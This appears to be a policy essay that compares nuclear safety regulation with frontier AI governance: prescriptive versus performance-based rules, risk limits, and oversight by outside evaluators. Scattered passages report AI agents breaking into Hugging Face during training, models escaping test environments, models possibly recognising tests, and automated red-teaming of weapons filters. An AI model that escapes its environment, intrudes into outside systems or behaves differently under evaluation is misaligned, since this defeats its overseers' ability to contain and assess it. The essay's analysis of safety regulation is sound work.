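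The United States has no licensing body for AI. Legislators dropped an office that might have become one when they amended SB 1047. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could take on the work, as Amodei suggests, but it would need new legal powers and staff who understand the newest models as well as the companies do. Company employees know the systems best, which is one reason he wants outside evaluators to work among them, as supervisors do in banks.

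The other common objection is that "adequate" would be meaningless in AI law, since no accepted engineering practice exists to define it. But the word was also barely defined in early nuclear law. White describes how the AEC first licensed reactors one at a time, using staff judgement and a few general requirements, and later turned its decisions into rules. An AI regulator could begin in the same way, with thresholds and safeguards taken from the companies' own frameworks.

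Case-by-case licensing of reactors also had drawbacks. It took a great deal of work from both the AEC and applicants, and applicants could not predict what the AEC would ask for. When the AEC changed its requirements in the 1970s, companies had to redesign reactors already under construction, which the Congressional Budget Office identified as a major source of delay. The AEC did not adopt general design criteria until 1971, 17 years after the Act. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a regulator as slow as the AEC would judge each new model by rules based on systems several generations older.

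An AI law would also have to keep its minimum standard from protecting developers that comply but are still unsafe. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japanese nuclear regulation before Fukushima, which found that officials and companies overlooked uncomfortable knowledge while complying with formal procedures. If a regulator presumed that any developer following its rules was safe, a danger missing from the rules could be overlooked in the same way. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with the rules. This would combine a minimum standard enforced in advance with the negligence test applied after harm occurs.

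American nuclear law instead caps what the industry must pay after an accident, under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Kierans and colleagues suggest that similar caps could persuade AI developers to accept federal certification. Under a cap, victims of a very large disaster might recover only part of their losses. They might do no better without one, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

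Amodei's plan would give states more freedom to regulate AI than they have to regulate reactor safety. He wants a federal AI law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter requirements. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the federal government alone regulates the radiation safety of nuclear plants, so a state cannot require an extra pump because it thinks the NRC's standard of adequate protection is too low. If Congress did the same for AI, California could no longer experiment with its own standard, and a federal regulator's mistake would apply in every state.

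## Prescribed safeguards or performance targets

A regulator that has decided how much protection to require must also decide how to word the requirement. A prescriptive rule specifies the measure to take, such as a wall that resists fire for three hours. A performance-based rule specifies the result to achieve but not how to achieve it.

### Wording and method are separate choices

Prescriptive rules and performance targets can each be based on either deterministic or probabilistic analysis, and all four combinations exist in nuclear power and aviation.

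| | Deterministic basis | Probabilistic basis |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | Keep duplicate safety cables more than 20 feet apart | Install separate equipment to start the backup water pumps if the control rods fail to shut the reactor down |
| Performance-based | Keep the fuel cladding below 2,200 °F after a pipe break | Keep each catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to about one in a billion flight hours |

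For its 1984 rule on failed control rods, the NRC compared how much risk each possible remedy would remove with what it would cost. The regulation requires owners to install the chosen equipment, but they don't have to calculate any probabilities themselves.

The cladding limit involves no probability, yet an owner may use any arrangement of pumps and pipes that keeps the metal cool enough. A rule can also leave the design open but prescribe how the owner must show compliance, as Appendix K did for the cladding temperature until 1988.

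### Twenty feet between cables

American nuclear plants have used both prescribed safeguards and performance targets for fire protection. After the 1975 cable fire at Browns Ferry, the NRC issued prescriptive rules called Appendix R. They cover plants licensed before 1979, according to the NRC's *RG 1.189, Revision 4*.

Where duplicate sets of safety cables run through the same area, Appendix R generally gives the owner three choices. The owner can separate them with a barrier that resists fire for three hours. The other two choices are a one-hour barrier, or a gap of more than 20 feet with nothing combustible in it, and both also require fire detectors and automatic fire suppression in the area.

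An inspector can check a 20-foot separation between cables with a tape measure, and the owner knows beforehand whether the plant will pass. But 20 feet does not give every plant the same protection. *Investigation of Twenty-Foot Separation Distance as a Fire Protection Method* (Cline, von Riesemann and Chavez, 1983) describes six full-scale fire tests, run for the NRC, on cables 20 feet apart. Some of the cables met a flame-resistance standard and some did not. Some were bare, some were shielded with ceramic blankets and metal covers, and some had a protective coating.

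All the cables that did not meet the standard short-circuited, even when covered or coated. Those that met it short-circuited only when left bare. The tests show that the distance alone was not enough. They do not show that a plant obeying the whole rule would lose both sets of cables, because the three kinds of protection did not include the automatic suppression that Appendix R also requires.

Appendix R was also hard to apply because the plants already existed. The NRC expected owners to finish the work by about the end of 1985. In a 1986 letter to owners, it reported that some had finished or nearly finished, while others had negotiated at length, kept asking for more time and barely begun. Some wanted until 1990 or later. Owners could also apply for exemptions, and the NRC granted hundreds, each after a separate argument about whether a particular area was already safe enough.

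### Letting owners calculate

In 2004 the NRC gave owners an alternative, the National Fire Protection Association's standard NFPA 805. An owner who adopts it must show that a fire anywhere in the plant would leave enough equipment working to bring the reactor to a safe and stable state. The owner can still show this with the old distances and barriers, or can use a fire model or a risk calculation instead.

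With a fire model, engineers compare the largest fire they expect in a room with the smallest one that would damage both sets of cables. Suppose the sets are 12 feet apart, the largest expected fire would release 200 kilowatts of heat, and damaging both sets would take 600 kilowatts. The owner can argue that this threefold margin is enough, without estimating how often fires start.

Engineers use a risk calculation to estimate how much more often the core would be damaged because the room falls short of the old rule. Suppose a serious fire starts there once in 500 years. It damages both sets of cables 1 time in 50 if they are 12 feet apart, and 1 time in 200 if they are 20 feet apart. When both sets are damaged, the rest of the plant's equipment fails to protect the core 1 time in 1,000.

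At 12 feet: 1/500 × 1/50 × 1/1,000 = 4 in 100 million a year

At 20 feet: 1/500 × 1/200 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 100 million a year

The 12-foot spacing adds 3 in 100 million a year to the frequency of core damage. Plants that have fully changed over to NFPA 805 can typically make a change without asking the NRC if it adds less than 10 in 100 million a year, meets a stricter limit for large early releases, and preserves defence in depth and safety margins. The 12-foot spacing would pass the core damage test. If the fire damaged both sets 1 time in 10 instead of 1 in 50, the increase would be 19 in 100 million, and the owner would need NRC approval.

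Owners could leave low-risk cables where they were and spend the money on more dangerous rooms. In return, they had to pay for a detailed fire study and keep it up to date. Inspectors got a ranking of the rooms by risk, including rooms that meet the 20-foot rule but are still dangerous. They can check the 20-foot rule with a tape measure, but to check a figure like 1 in 50 they have to judge the fire model, the analysts' assumptions and the scarce data on large fires. Owners of dozens of reactors, including Browns Ferry, have switched, while others have kept the older rules.

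### Rewriting the nuclear rules

The NRC is moving further towards performance targets. Part 53, its new optional route for licensing reactors, sets goals that reactors of any type can meet, such as limits on the radiation dose outside the plant. Many older rules assume a water-cooled reactor. For example, one requires zirconium cladding to stay below 2,200 °F, but some new designs have no zirconium cladding.

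In an executive order of May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to overhaul its regulations. The agency was to propose new rules within nine months, finish them within 18, and decide each application for a new reactor within 18 months. It was also to reconsider two foundations of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. The other is the principle of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which requires owners to reduce doses below the legal limits where they reasonably can.

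The order asked the NRC to consider fixed radiation limits instead. A fixed limit is easier to check than a duty to do whatever is reasonable, but an owner who has met it has no further reason to reduce doses.

The deadline for final rules fell in late November 2026, too early for the NRC to finish the licensing overhaul it had proposed in July. The proposal would let owners depart from some fixed numerical limits, so more of the safety case would depend on analyses that the owner writes and the NRC reviews.

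Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object to the speed of the changes and the motive behind them in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the AI industry. They argue that AI companies' demand for electricity has put unprecedented pressure on regulators to give up established principles without well-researched replacements, and that the changes make the NRC less independent. They write that AI companies want 5 to 50 gigawatts of extra nuclear power by 2028, while a large reactor supplies at most about 1 gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop.

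They wrote before the July 2026 proposal, so they could not judge its details, and there is a good case for technology-neutral rules that does not depend on AI companies' needs. But their concern about independence matters more for performance targets than for prescriptive rules, because a hurried reviewer may accept a fire model without finding its weakest assumption, while even a hurried inspector can measure 20 feet.

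Guerra and Khlaaf also criticise plans to have language models draft licensing documents. They argue that applicants write these documents partly to work out why the plant is safe, and that generated text cannot do this for the engineers. This objection too is strongest for performance-based rules, which rely more on the applicant's own argument to show that the plant is safe.

### Anthropic replaces its levels with arguments

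Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy tied each capability threshold to a named level of protection, such as ASL-3, and the company promised to pause if it could not provide that level.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a detailed and mostly hostile commentary, version 3.0 of the policy replaced most of this with a requirement to make a strong argument that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards, but now sets out further plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it can change. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and updates its assessment when it releases a significantly different model.

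Anthropic justifies dropping the unconditional pause by arguing that if one company stops while others continue with weaker protection, the world could end up less safe. It promises to hold back only if it is ahead of its competitors. It separately lists what it thinks the law should require of every developer.

A fixed link between thresholds and safeguards has a weakness, because companies have to write it before they know what the models or the defences will look like, as OpenAI found when Astra neared its Critical threshold. thezvi accepts that nobody can know every danger in advance, but he objects that Anthropic now decides for itself what counts as a strong argument, and that a company can always convince itself if the matter is important enough to it. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, also criticised Anthropic for giving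 up its commitment to slow or stop.

One example of Anthropic's new approach is its February 2026 goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outside participants in its "bug bounty", a programme that pays people who find such weaknesses. The company left the method open and gave itself until January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company built an automated system, compared it with bug bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal met on October 6.

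This is a proper performance target, and the comparison with outsiders gives it a benchmark that Anthropic did not invent. But Anthropic chose the target, ran the comparison and judged the result. Matching the bounty hunters also does not show that the filters would stop a better-funded attacker.

The Risk Reports rely more on judgement. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims to argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophe by acting against its intentions. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour generally. Anthropic supports this with four lines of evidence, from earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, its actual training methods and its alignment tests. Each line alone supports only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

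The combined strength of four moderately reassuring lines of evidence depends on how independent they are. Suppose each line is three times as likely to look reassuring for a safe model as for a misaligned one, and the odds start out even. If the four lines are independent, the odds in favour of safety become 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81 to 1. If all four share one blind spot, they count as only one line, and the odds are 3 to 1. Anthropic lists the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken several lines at once. Readers cannot tell from the words "very unlikely" alone how much the company allowed for this.

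### OpenAI asks for both

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines under which staff should document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. Ideally, they would write a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it does not claim to meet that standard yet. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public use, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

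A safety case is performance-based, since the team decides how to show that the run is safe. OpenAI therefore added checks on the argument. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and separately estimates the risk, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. These details come from *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. The dissenting report is a good remedy when a team has convinced itself that its run is safe, but the report's writer and all the reviewers work for the same company.

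Other parts of the guidelines are prescriptive. Staff must store records of what the models did in a form nobody can alter. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run stops automatically.

OpenAI's strictest rule is that frontier models have no live internet access during training. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had cut back models' internet connections but kept some for measurement, logging and authentication services. It then had AI agents attack those services, and the agents found weaknesses in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

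OpenAI stopped judging which connections were safe enough and banned them all, much as the NRC chose a fixed distance for cables. An auditor can check the ban more easily than a claim that any permitted connections are secure. But the ban still needs testing, because the September incident happened in a system that OpenAI had meant to be cut off from the internet. OpenAI also decides when to lift the ban. It bases the ban on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, so a change in any of these could give it a reason to relax the ban.

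### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case for starting AI regulation with principles, which are broad requirements such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure". A principle is vaguer than a performance target such as 2,200 °F, while a rule names the exact test that a developer must run. Rules are easier to enforce and make it clearer to companies what they must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better, but they leave companies less certain about what is required and are expensive to enforce.

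They recommend that legislators begin with principles, plus a few rules where practice is ready, and move towards rules over time. Meanwhile regulators and third parties should watch closely how developers comply, and governments should urgently build up their own expertise. The argument depends on seven assumptions:

- people understand the risks poorly, and the risks change fast
- many safety practices are still new
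- developers are best placed to improve those practices
- developers' incentives do not match the public interest
- regulators have limited expertise and access to information
- regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules
- developers can cope with uncertain requirements

If these turn out to be wrong, Schuett and colleagues write, a more rules-heavy approach might be better.

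Nuclear history fits the proposed order, since detailed rules such as Appendix R followed years of case-by-case licensing, often after accidents. There may also be a later stage. The NRC offered plant owners NFPA 805 after almost 30 years of further fires, tests and research, when engineers could measure how close a plant was to its target. Like NFPA 805, a requirement that AI be "safe" leaves the means open, but there is no agreed way to measure the result.

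Events in 2026 support most of the assumptions. OpenAI underestimated the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and it still only aspires to produce safety cases. Developers have also created new practices faster than any legislature has. One of them, the ban on live internet access, came within three months of the break-in, while Appendix R took five years after the Browns Ferry fire.

Schuett and colleagues expect regulators to judge companies' practices with limited access to information, so they call for close oversight and more public expertise. The United States has flexible requirements but no public body that can check them as the NRC checks a reactor. Developers therefore interpret their own principles, although Schuett and colleagues assume that developers' incentives differ from the public's.

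### Who can check the result

In nuclear power, too, the plant's owner holds most of the evidence. But the NRC can demand it, keeps inspectors at the plants, and can pay for its own experiments, as it did with the 20-foot fire tests. It can also order a plant to shut down.

AI developers have started to give outsiders internal access. Anthropic is giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team, excluding customer data, legal material and details of how its models are built. METR will publish its findings, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only defined kinds of confidential information, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

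OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo Research is narrower. Six people will work inside the company for four months and examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

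These terms give readers more than a company's own claims. According to thezvi, METR has questioned the method behind Anthropic's risk assessment while agreeing that the risk is low, so access can produce criticism. But neither METR nor Apollo can stop a model they think has failed its target.

The American government has shown that it can stop a frontier model, but it has no standing requirements against which to judge one. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters report published by CNA. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national requirements based on capability. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a plan from the advocacy group ARI, combines clear rules for blocking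 a dangerous model with independent checks that developers meet the standards and that the standards work.

Until outsiders can measure results, legislators have good reason to prescribe the safeguards that are easier to check, such as unalterable records and automatic stops. These would also preserve the evidence needed for a later performance target. The drawback of prescribing safeguards is the box-ticking that Schuett and colleagues describe.

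Another concern is who pays the evaluators. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result, CNA reports. Nuclear plant owners also pay for their oversight, because the NRC recovers most of its budget from fees. But they cannot switch to a more lenient regulator, whereas a developer who disliked one evaluator's findings might be able to hire another.

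## Combining capability thresholds with limits on risk

A regulator can require both fixed protections and a calculated limit on risk. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using PRA more widely to complement its deterministic rules and support defence in depth. The NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), a guide known as RG 1.174, explains how to do this for changes at existing plants. Touzet and colleagues recommend a similar combination for AI, and other researchers and the European Union have proposed ways to implement one.

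### Changing a reactor's licence

Suppose a plant's owner wants to test certain valves less often than the licence requires. The owner can use the guide, which is not compulsory, to show the NRC that the change is acceptable. The change has to satisfy five principles:

- It meets current regulations, unless the owner explicitly asks for an exemption.
- It is consistent with defence in depth.
- It keeps sufficient safety margins.
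- Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the safety goals of 1986.
- The owner monitors its effects afterwards.

For the principle on risk, the owner calculates how much the change would increase the frequency of core damage and of large early releases. The change has to pass on both measures.

| Added core damage, per year | Added large early releases, per year | What the NRC normally does |
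|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the change, even if the owner has not calculated the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for releases |
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not consider it |

These numerical limits alone would allow some alarming changes. The hypothetical reactor in the event tree example has two emergency cooling trains and a core damage frequency of 1 in 10 million a year. If the owner removed one train, that frequency would rise to 1 in 100,000 a year. The increase of 9.9 in a million a year is just inside the middle band, as is the increase in large releases. But the plant would break the single-failure criterion, because it would have no emergency cooling if the remaining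 train failed.

Removing the containment building would look even more acceptable judged by estimated risk alone. The estimated frequency of large releases at the same reactor would rise from 1 in 100 million a year to 1 in 10 million. The NRC puts that increase in its lowest band, "very small", although the owner would have removed a whole layer of protection.

The NRC would reject both changes under the other principles. It wants owners to examine each layer with traditional engineering methods as well as PRA, because a PRA cannot include failures that nobody has foreseen. According to the guide, "None of the individual analyses is sufficient in and of itself."

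In theory, the NRC could let owners drop every measure that adequate protection does not require and that costs more than its benefits justify. Instead, it allows only small increases in risk, because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing, even in a mature industry.

Owners normally compare the mean of their estimate with the table, then check whether other reasonable assumptions would push the result into a worse band. The NRC treats the boundaries between bands as approximate and reviews a change more closely when the result is near one. But where owners may approve their own changes, they have to treat the numbers as strict limits. AI developers approve nearly all their own releases, so by the same reasoning their limits would be strict too.

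### Three proposals for AI

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe two ways for a company to use a risk threshold, which is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. The company can estimate each model's risk before release and compare it with the limit, or it can use the limit earlier to decide where to set its capability thresholds. In the second case, it builds a risk model, finds the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit, sets the capability threshold there, and chooses safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

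They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds, because testers can measure a model's ability more reliably than anyone can estimate its risk. The risk limit should inform the choice of thresholds but not dictate it. They would give the limit more weight if risk estimates improved.

They argue for a limit on risk because capability thresholds chosen without one may allow very different amounts of harm. For example, a company's hacking threshold could allow a hundred times more expected harm than its biology threshold without anyone noticing. They also think companies mostly ask whether a capability could cause disaster and neglect how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict.

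*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025) proposes that developers derive both capability thresholds and safeguard requirements from a limit on risk. A developer first states a risk tolerance, such as a maximum yearly chance of a certain amount of damage, then uses a risk model to turn it into paired values for two indicators. The key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, for example by its score on a hacking test. The key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work, for example by how often users get past them. When the model reaches a set value on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach the paired value on the control indicator, and if they cannot, development stops.

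Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, danger and strength of safeguards) determine the third. Suppose the tolerance is a 1 percent yearly chance of a major cyberattack, and a model without safeguards would bring a 20 percent chance. If the risk falls in proportion to the share of attempts that the safeguards block, they have to block:

1 − 0.01/0.20 = 95%

If the risk tolerance is 1 percent, a model that would bring a 20 percent chance of harm without safeguards needs safeguards that cut that risk by 95 percent. A model that would bring a 50 percent chance needs a 98 percent cut. These requirements depend on the estimate of the unprotected risk. If the true chance for the first model is 40 percent, a 95 percent cut leaves a 2 percent risk, twice the tolerance.

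Campos and colleagues acknowledge that linking test scores to risk is still difficult. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60 percent on Cybench needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1 percent. That security protects the weights against theft but would not stop a paying customer from misusing the model. A real rule would also need a control indicator for customer misuse, which the framework provides for elsewhere.

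*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) later used these terms to assess what companies have published, and calls for a risk model that justifies each pair of thresholds.

### The European code

The third proposal is already in use. Companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although following it is not conclusive proof. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", and four of the chapter's measures together form a hybrid.

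Measure 3.4 requires a company to estimate "the probability and severity of harm" for each risk, using numbers or a word such as "moderate".

Under Measure 4.1, the company must set measurable risk tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", including at least one that the model has not reached. It may add risk estimates to the definition. It must explain how using the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. When it applies the tiers, it must include a safety margin "appropriate for the systemic risk" that allows for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and people getting around safeguards.

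Measure 4.2 lets a company proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and assess the risks again. Under Measure 7.2, the company gives the EU's AI Office a detailed justification that describes the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

The code requires capability thresholds, a risk estimate and a margin, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable. It resembles RG 1.174, except that RG 1.174 gives numerical guidelines for acceptable risk.

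| | Limit on risk | What decides whether a model goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Likelihood and severity, ideally set by regulators | Mainly capability thresholds, which the limit helps to set |
| Campos and colleagues | A numerical tolerance, ideally set by regulators | Whether safeguards reach the level derived from the tolerance |
| European Commission's code | The company's own criteria, with or without numbers | The company's finding that the risk is acceptable, with a margin |

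The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives it as August 24. Some questions concerned safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release.

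On November 6 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments, including how many there had been and which had occurred in Europe. The companies have to report such incidents, but the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

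The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. As far as public reporting shows, the Commission has not yet ruled on whether any company's tiers, acceptance criteria or safety margin are good enough, so outsiders don't know how strictly it will read Measure 4.1.

### A rule worked through four cases

A hypothetical rule shows what a capability threshold and a risk limit each contribute. Suppose the rule covers cyberattacks that do at least $1 billion in damage. Attackers make 200 serious attempts a year, and without AI each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, so one succeeds about every 50 years.

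The rule has two parts, and passing one does not excuse failing the other:

- **Threshold:** a model that completes a simulated attack in at least 50 percent of its attempts must have a fixed set of safeguards, whatever its estimated risk.
- **Limit:** no developer may release a model that adds more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a $1 billion attack.

Experts estimate how much each model adds to an attacker's chance of success. The developer multiplies this estimate by the number of attempts that would use the model.

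| Model and release | Test score | Attempts × added chance | Added yearly risk | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, open to the public | 10% | 200 × 0.2 in 10,000 | 0.4% | Release and monitor |
| Model B, open to the public | 40% | 200 × 0.6 in 10,000 | 1.2% | Hold until the risk is below 1% |
| Model C, vetted customers only | 70% | 10 × 2 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Install the fixed safeguards, then release |
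| Model C, open to the public | 70% | 200 × 2 in 10,000 | 4% | Install the fixed safeguards and hold until the risk is below 1% |

A developer that used only the threshold would release Model B, because the model gives each attacker only moderate help. The probabilistic estimate shows the danger because it also includes the number of attackers. If the developer restricted access so that attackers could use the model in only 150 attempts a year, the added risk would fall to 0.9 percent and the developer could release Model B.

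A developer that used only the limit would release Model C to vetted customers without the fixed safeguards, since the estimated risk is a fifth of the limit. That estimate assumes the vetting works. If criminals stole enough accounts to make 100 attempts a year, the added risk would be 2 percent. The deterministic threshold protects against this error in the estimate because it requires the safeguards whether or not anyone foresaw the stolen accounts.

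Opening Model C to the public would trigger both parts of the rule. The threshold determines which safeguards the developer must install, and the limit determines how well they must work. To lower the risk from 4 percent to 1 percent, the safeguards must stop three-quarters of the attempts. If they stopped only half, the developer would have to wait before release, even with every required safeguard installed.

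Model A passes both parts. Either it is safe enough or both parts have missed something, so the developer has to keep monitoring it after release, as RG 1.174 requires of plant owners. If the records later showed 600 attempts a year using Model A instead of 200, the added risk would be 1.2 percent and the developer would have to act.

### When the estimate is too uncertain to use

Experts may agree on Model C's test score and still disagree about what it means for crime. Suppose their estimates of the added chance of success range from 0.1 to 5 in 10,000. Public release would then add between 0.2 and about 10 percent a year, a range that includes the 1 percent limit. For a biological attack, the range would probably be wider.

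Comparing the top of the range with the limit would block almost every capable model, while comparing the middle would hide how uncertain the estimate is. The rule therefore needs a fallback fixed in advance. For example, if the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom and the limit falls between them, the developer sets the estimate aside and lowers the capability threshold from 50 to 25 percent. Model B, which scored 40 percent, would then need the fixed safeguards. The developer would also have to keep the weights on its own computers so that it could still withdraw the model.

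The fallback has to be stricter than the ordinary rule for models like these. Otherwise, a developer that expected a high risk estimate would benefit from producing a vague one.

Alternatively, the NRC suggests designing the change so that the main uncertainties do not affect the decision. If only vetted customers could use Model C, even the highest estimate would give 10 × 5 in 10,000, or 0.5 percent, which is below the limit. The decision would then depend on the figure of 10 attempts, which the developer can at least compare with its account records.

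### Who sets the limit

The 1 percent limit is invented, and no public authority has set a real one for frontier AI. Whoever sets one must weigh possible harms against benefits and decide how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to treat uncertainty. A company has no mandate to make those choices for the people its model might hurt. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limit. Campos and colleagues agree, and cite aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration decides how rare a catastrophic failure must be.

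The usual reply is that outsiders can dispute a stated limit but not an unstated one, which is also why Collman and colleagues want companies to publish risk estimates. This is a good reason for companies to publish limits now, but it does not solve the problem of addition. If ten companies each added exactly 1 percent a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one major attack because of AI would be:

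1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems, so somebody has to divide it among the companies, which no company can do alone. Total risk could also grow over time if a developer released several models a year, even if each one stayed below the limit. The NRC expects its reviewers to consider the cumulative effect of successive changes at a plant. An AI regulator would have to consider cumulative effects across companies as well, perhaps starting from a minimum level of safety required regardless of cost, like the NRC's adequate protection standard.

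### Shading the estimate

Model B exceeds the limit by only 0.2 percentage points. If its developer assumed 160 attempts a year instead of 200, the added risk would be 0.96 percent and the model would pass. Few outsiders could prove that 160 was wrong. A limit set in advance stops a company from deciding, after seeing the result, that the risk was acceptable all along. But as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, a limit also gives companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

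The threshold partly protects against understated risk estimates, because a developer whose model crosses it must apply the fixed safeguards however low the estimate is. But Model B is below the threshold, so only its risk estimate would stop it, and the threshold gives no protection if that estimate is understated.

The NRC's requirement to test other reasonable assumptions is more useful here. Model B fails if we assume 200 attempts, a reasonable alternative to 160. The requirement works only if someone other than the developer decides which assumptions are reasonable. A nuclear plant's owner must justify its methods and data, and NRC staff then judge the whole application themselves.

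European officials are working on some of what that would require. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret the code, distinguishes the people who own a risk from those who oversee its management and those who provide assurance. That separation would be lost if the same executive were responsible for both a model's release and its risk estimate. According to etailment, the Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing models. The Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise on embedded evaluations of models with systemic risk.

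These steps would mainly help to check a model's abilities. To check the number of attempts, a regulator would need crime reports and the developer's own records of misuse.

### One faulty test, two wrong answers

The most damaging objection is that both parts of the rule may depend on the same tests. Suppose testers use poor tools and Model C completes the simulated attack in only 10 percent of its attempts. That score is far below the threshold, and experts who start from it will also estimate a low risk. Model C then looks the same as Model A, so the developer opens it to the public. Everyone believes the added risk is 0.4 percent a year, but it is actually 4 percent.

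Like AI safeguards that share a weakness, two checks can fail together. If each check misses 1 dangerous model in 10, and the same weak testing causes half of the misses in each, together they would miss about 5 in 100, rather than 1 in 100 if their misses were independent.

Using both checks delays more safe models than using either alone. If each wrongly holds back 1 safe model in 10, independently of the other, together they delay 19 in 100. Developers and their customers could therefore bear the delays of two checks and get little more protection than a single good one would give.

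The remedy is to base the estimate partly on evidence from outside the developer's tests. Campos and colleagues recommend monitoring external indicators, such as growing use of AI in cybercrime. The European Commission's code requires companies to take account of serious incidents, and their safety margin may reflect how accurate similar past assessments were. A developer could check how much its earlier models' scores on the simulated attack rose after outsiders had worked with them for six months. If the typical rise was 20 percentage points, the developer could lower the threshold from 50 percent to 30 percent.

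Evidence from incidents has limits too. ECO reports that, according to Virkkunen, companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, so their records may be incomplete. The evidence also comes too late to help a developer that has already published a model's weights, or one whose agents break into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. For those cases a developer needs protections that do not depend on any test result, such as isolating every new model before its first evaluation, even if its predecessor seemed harmless.
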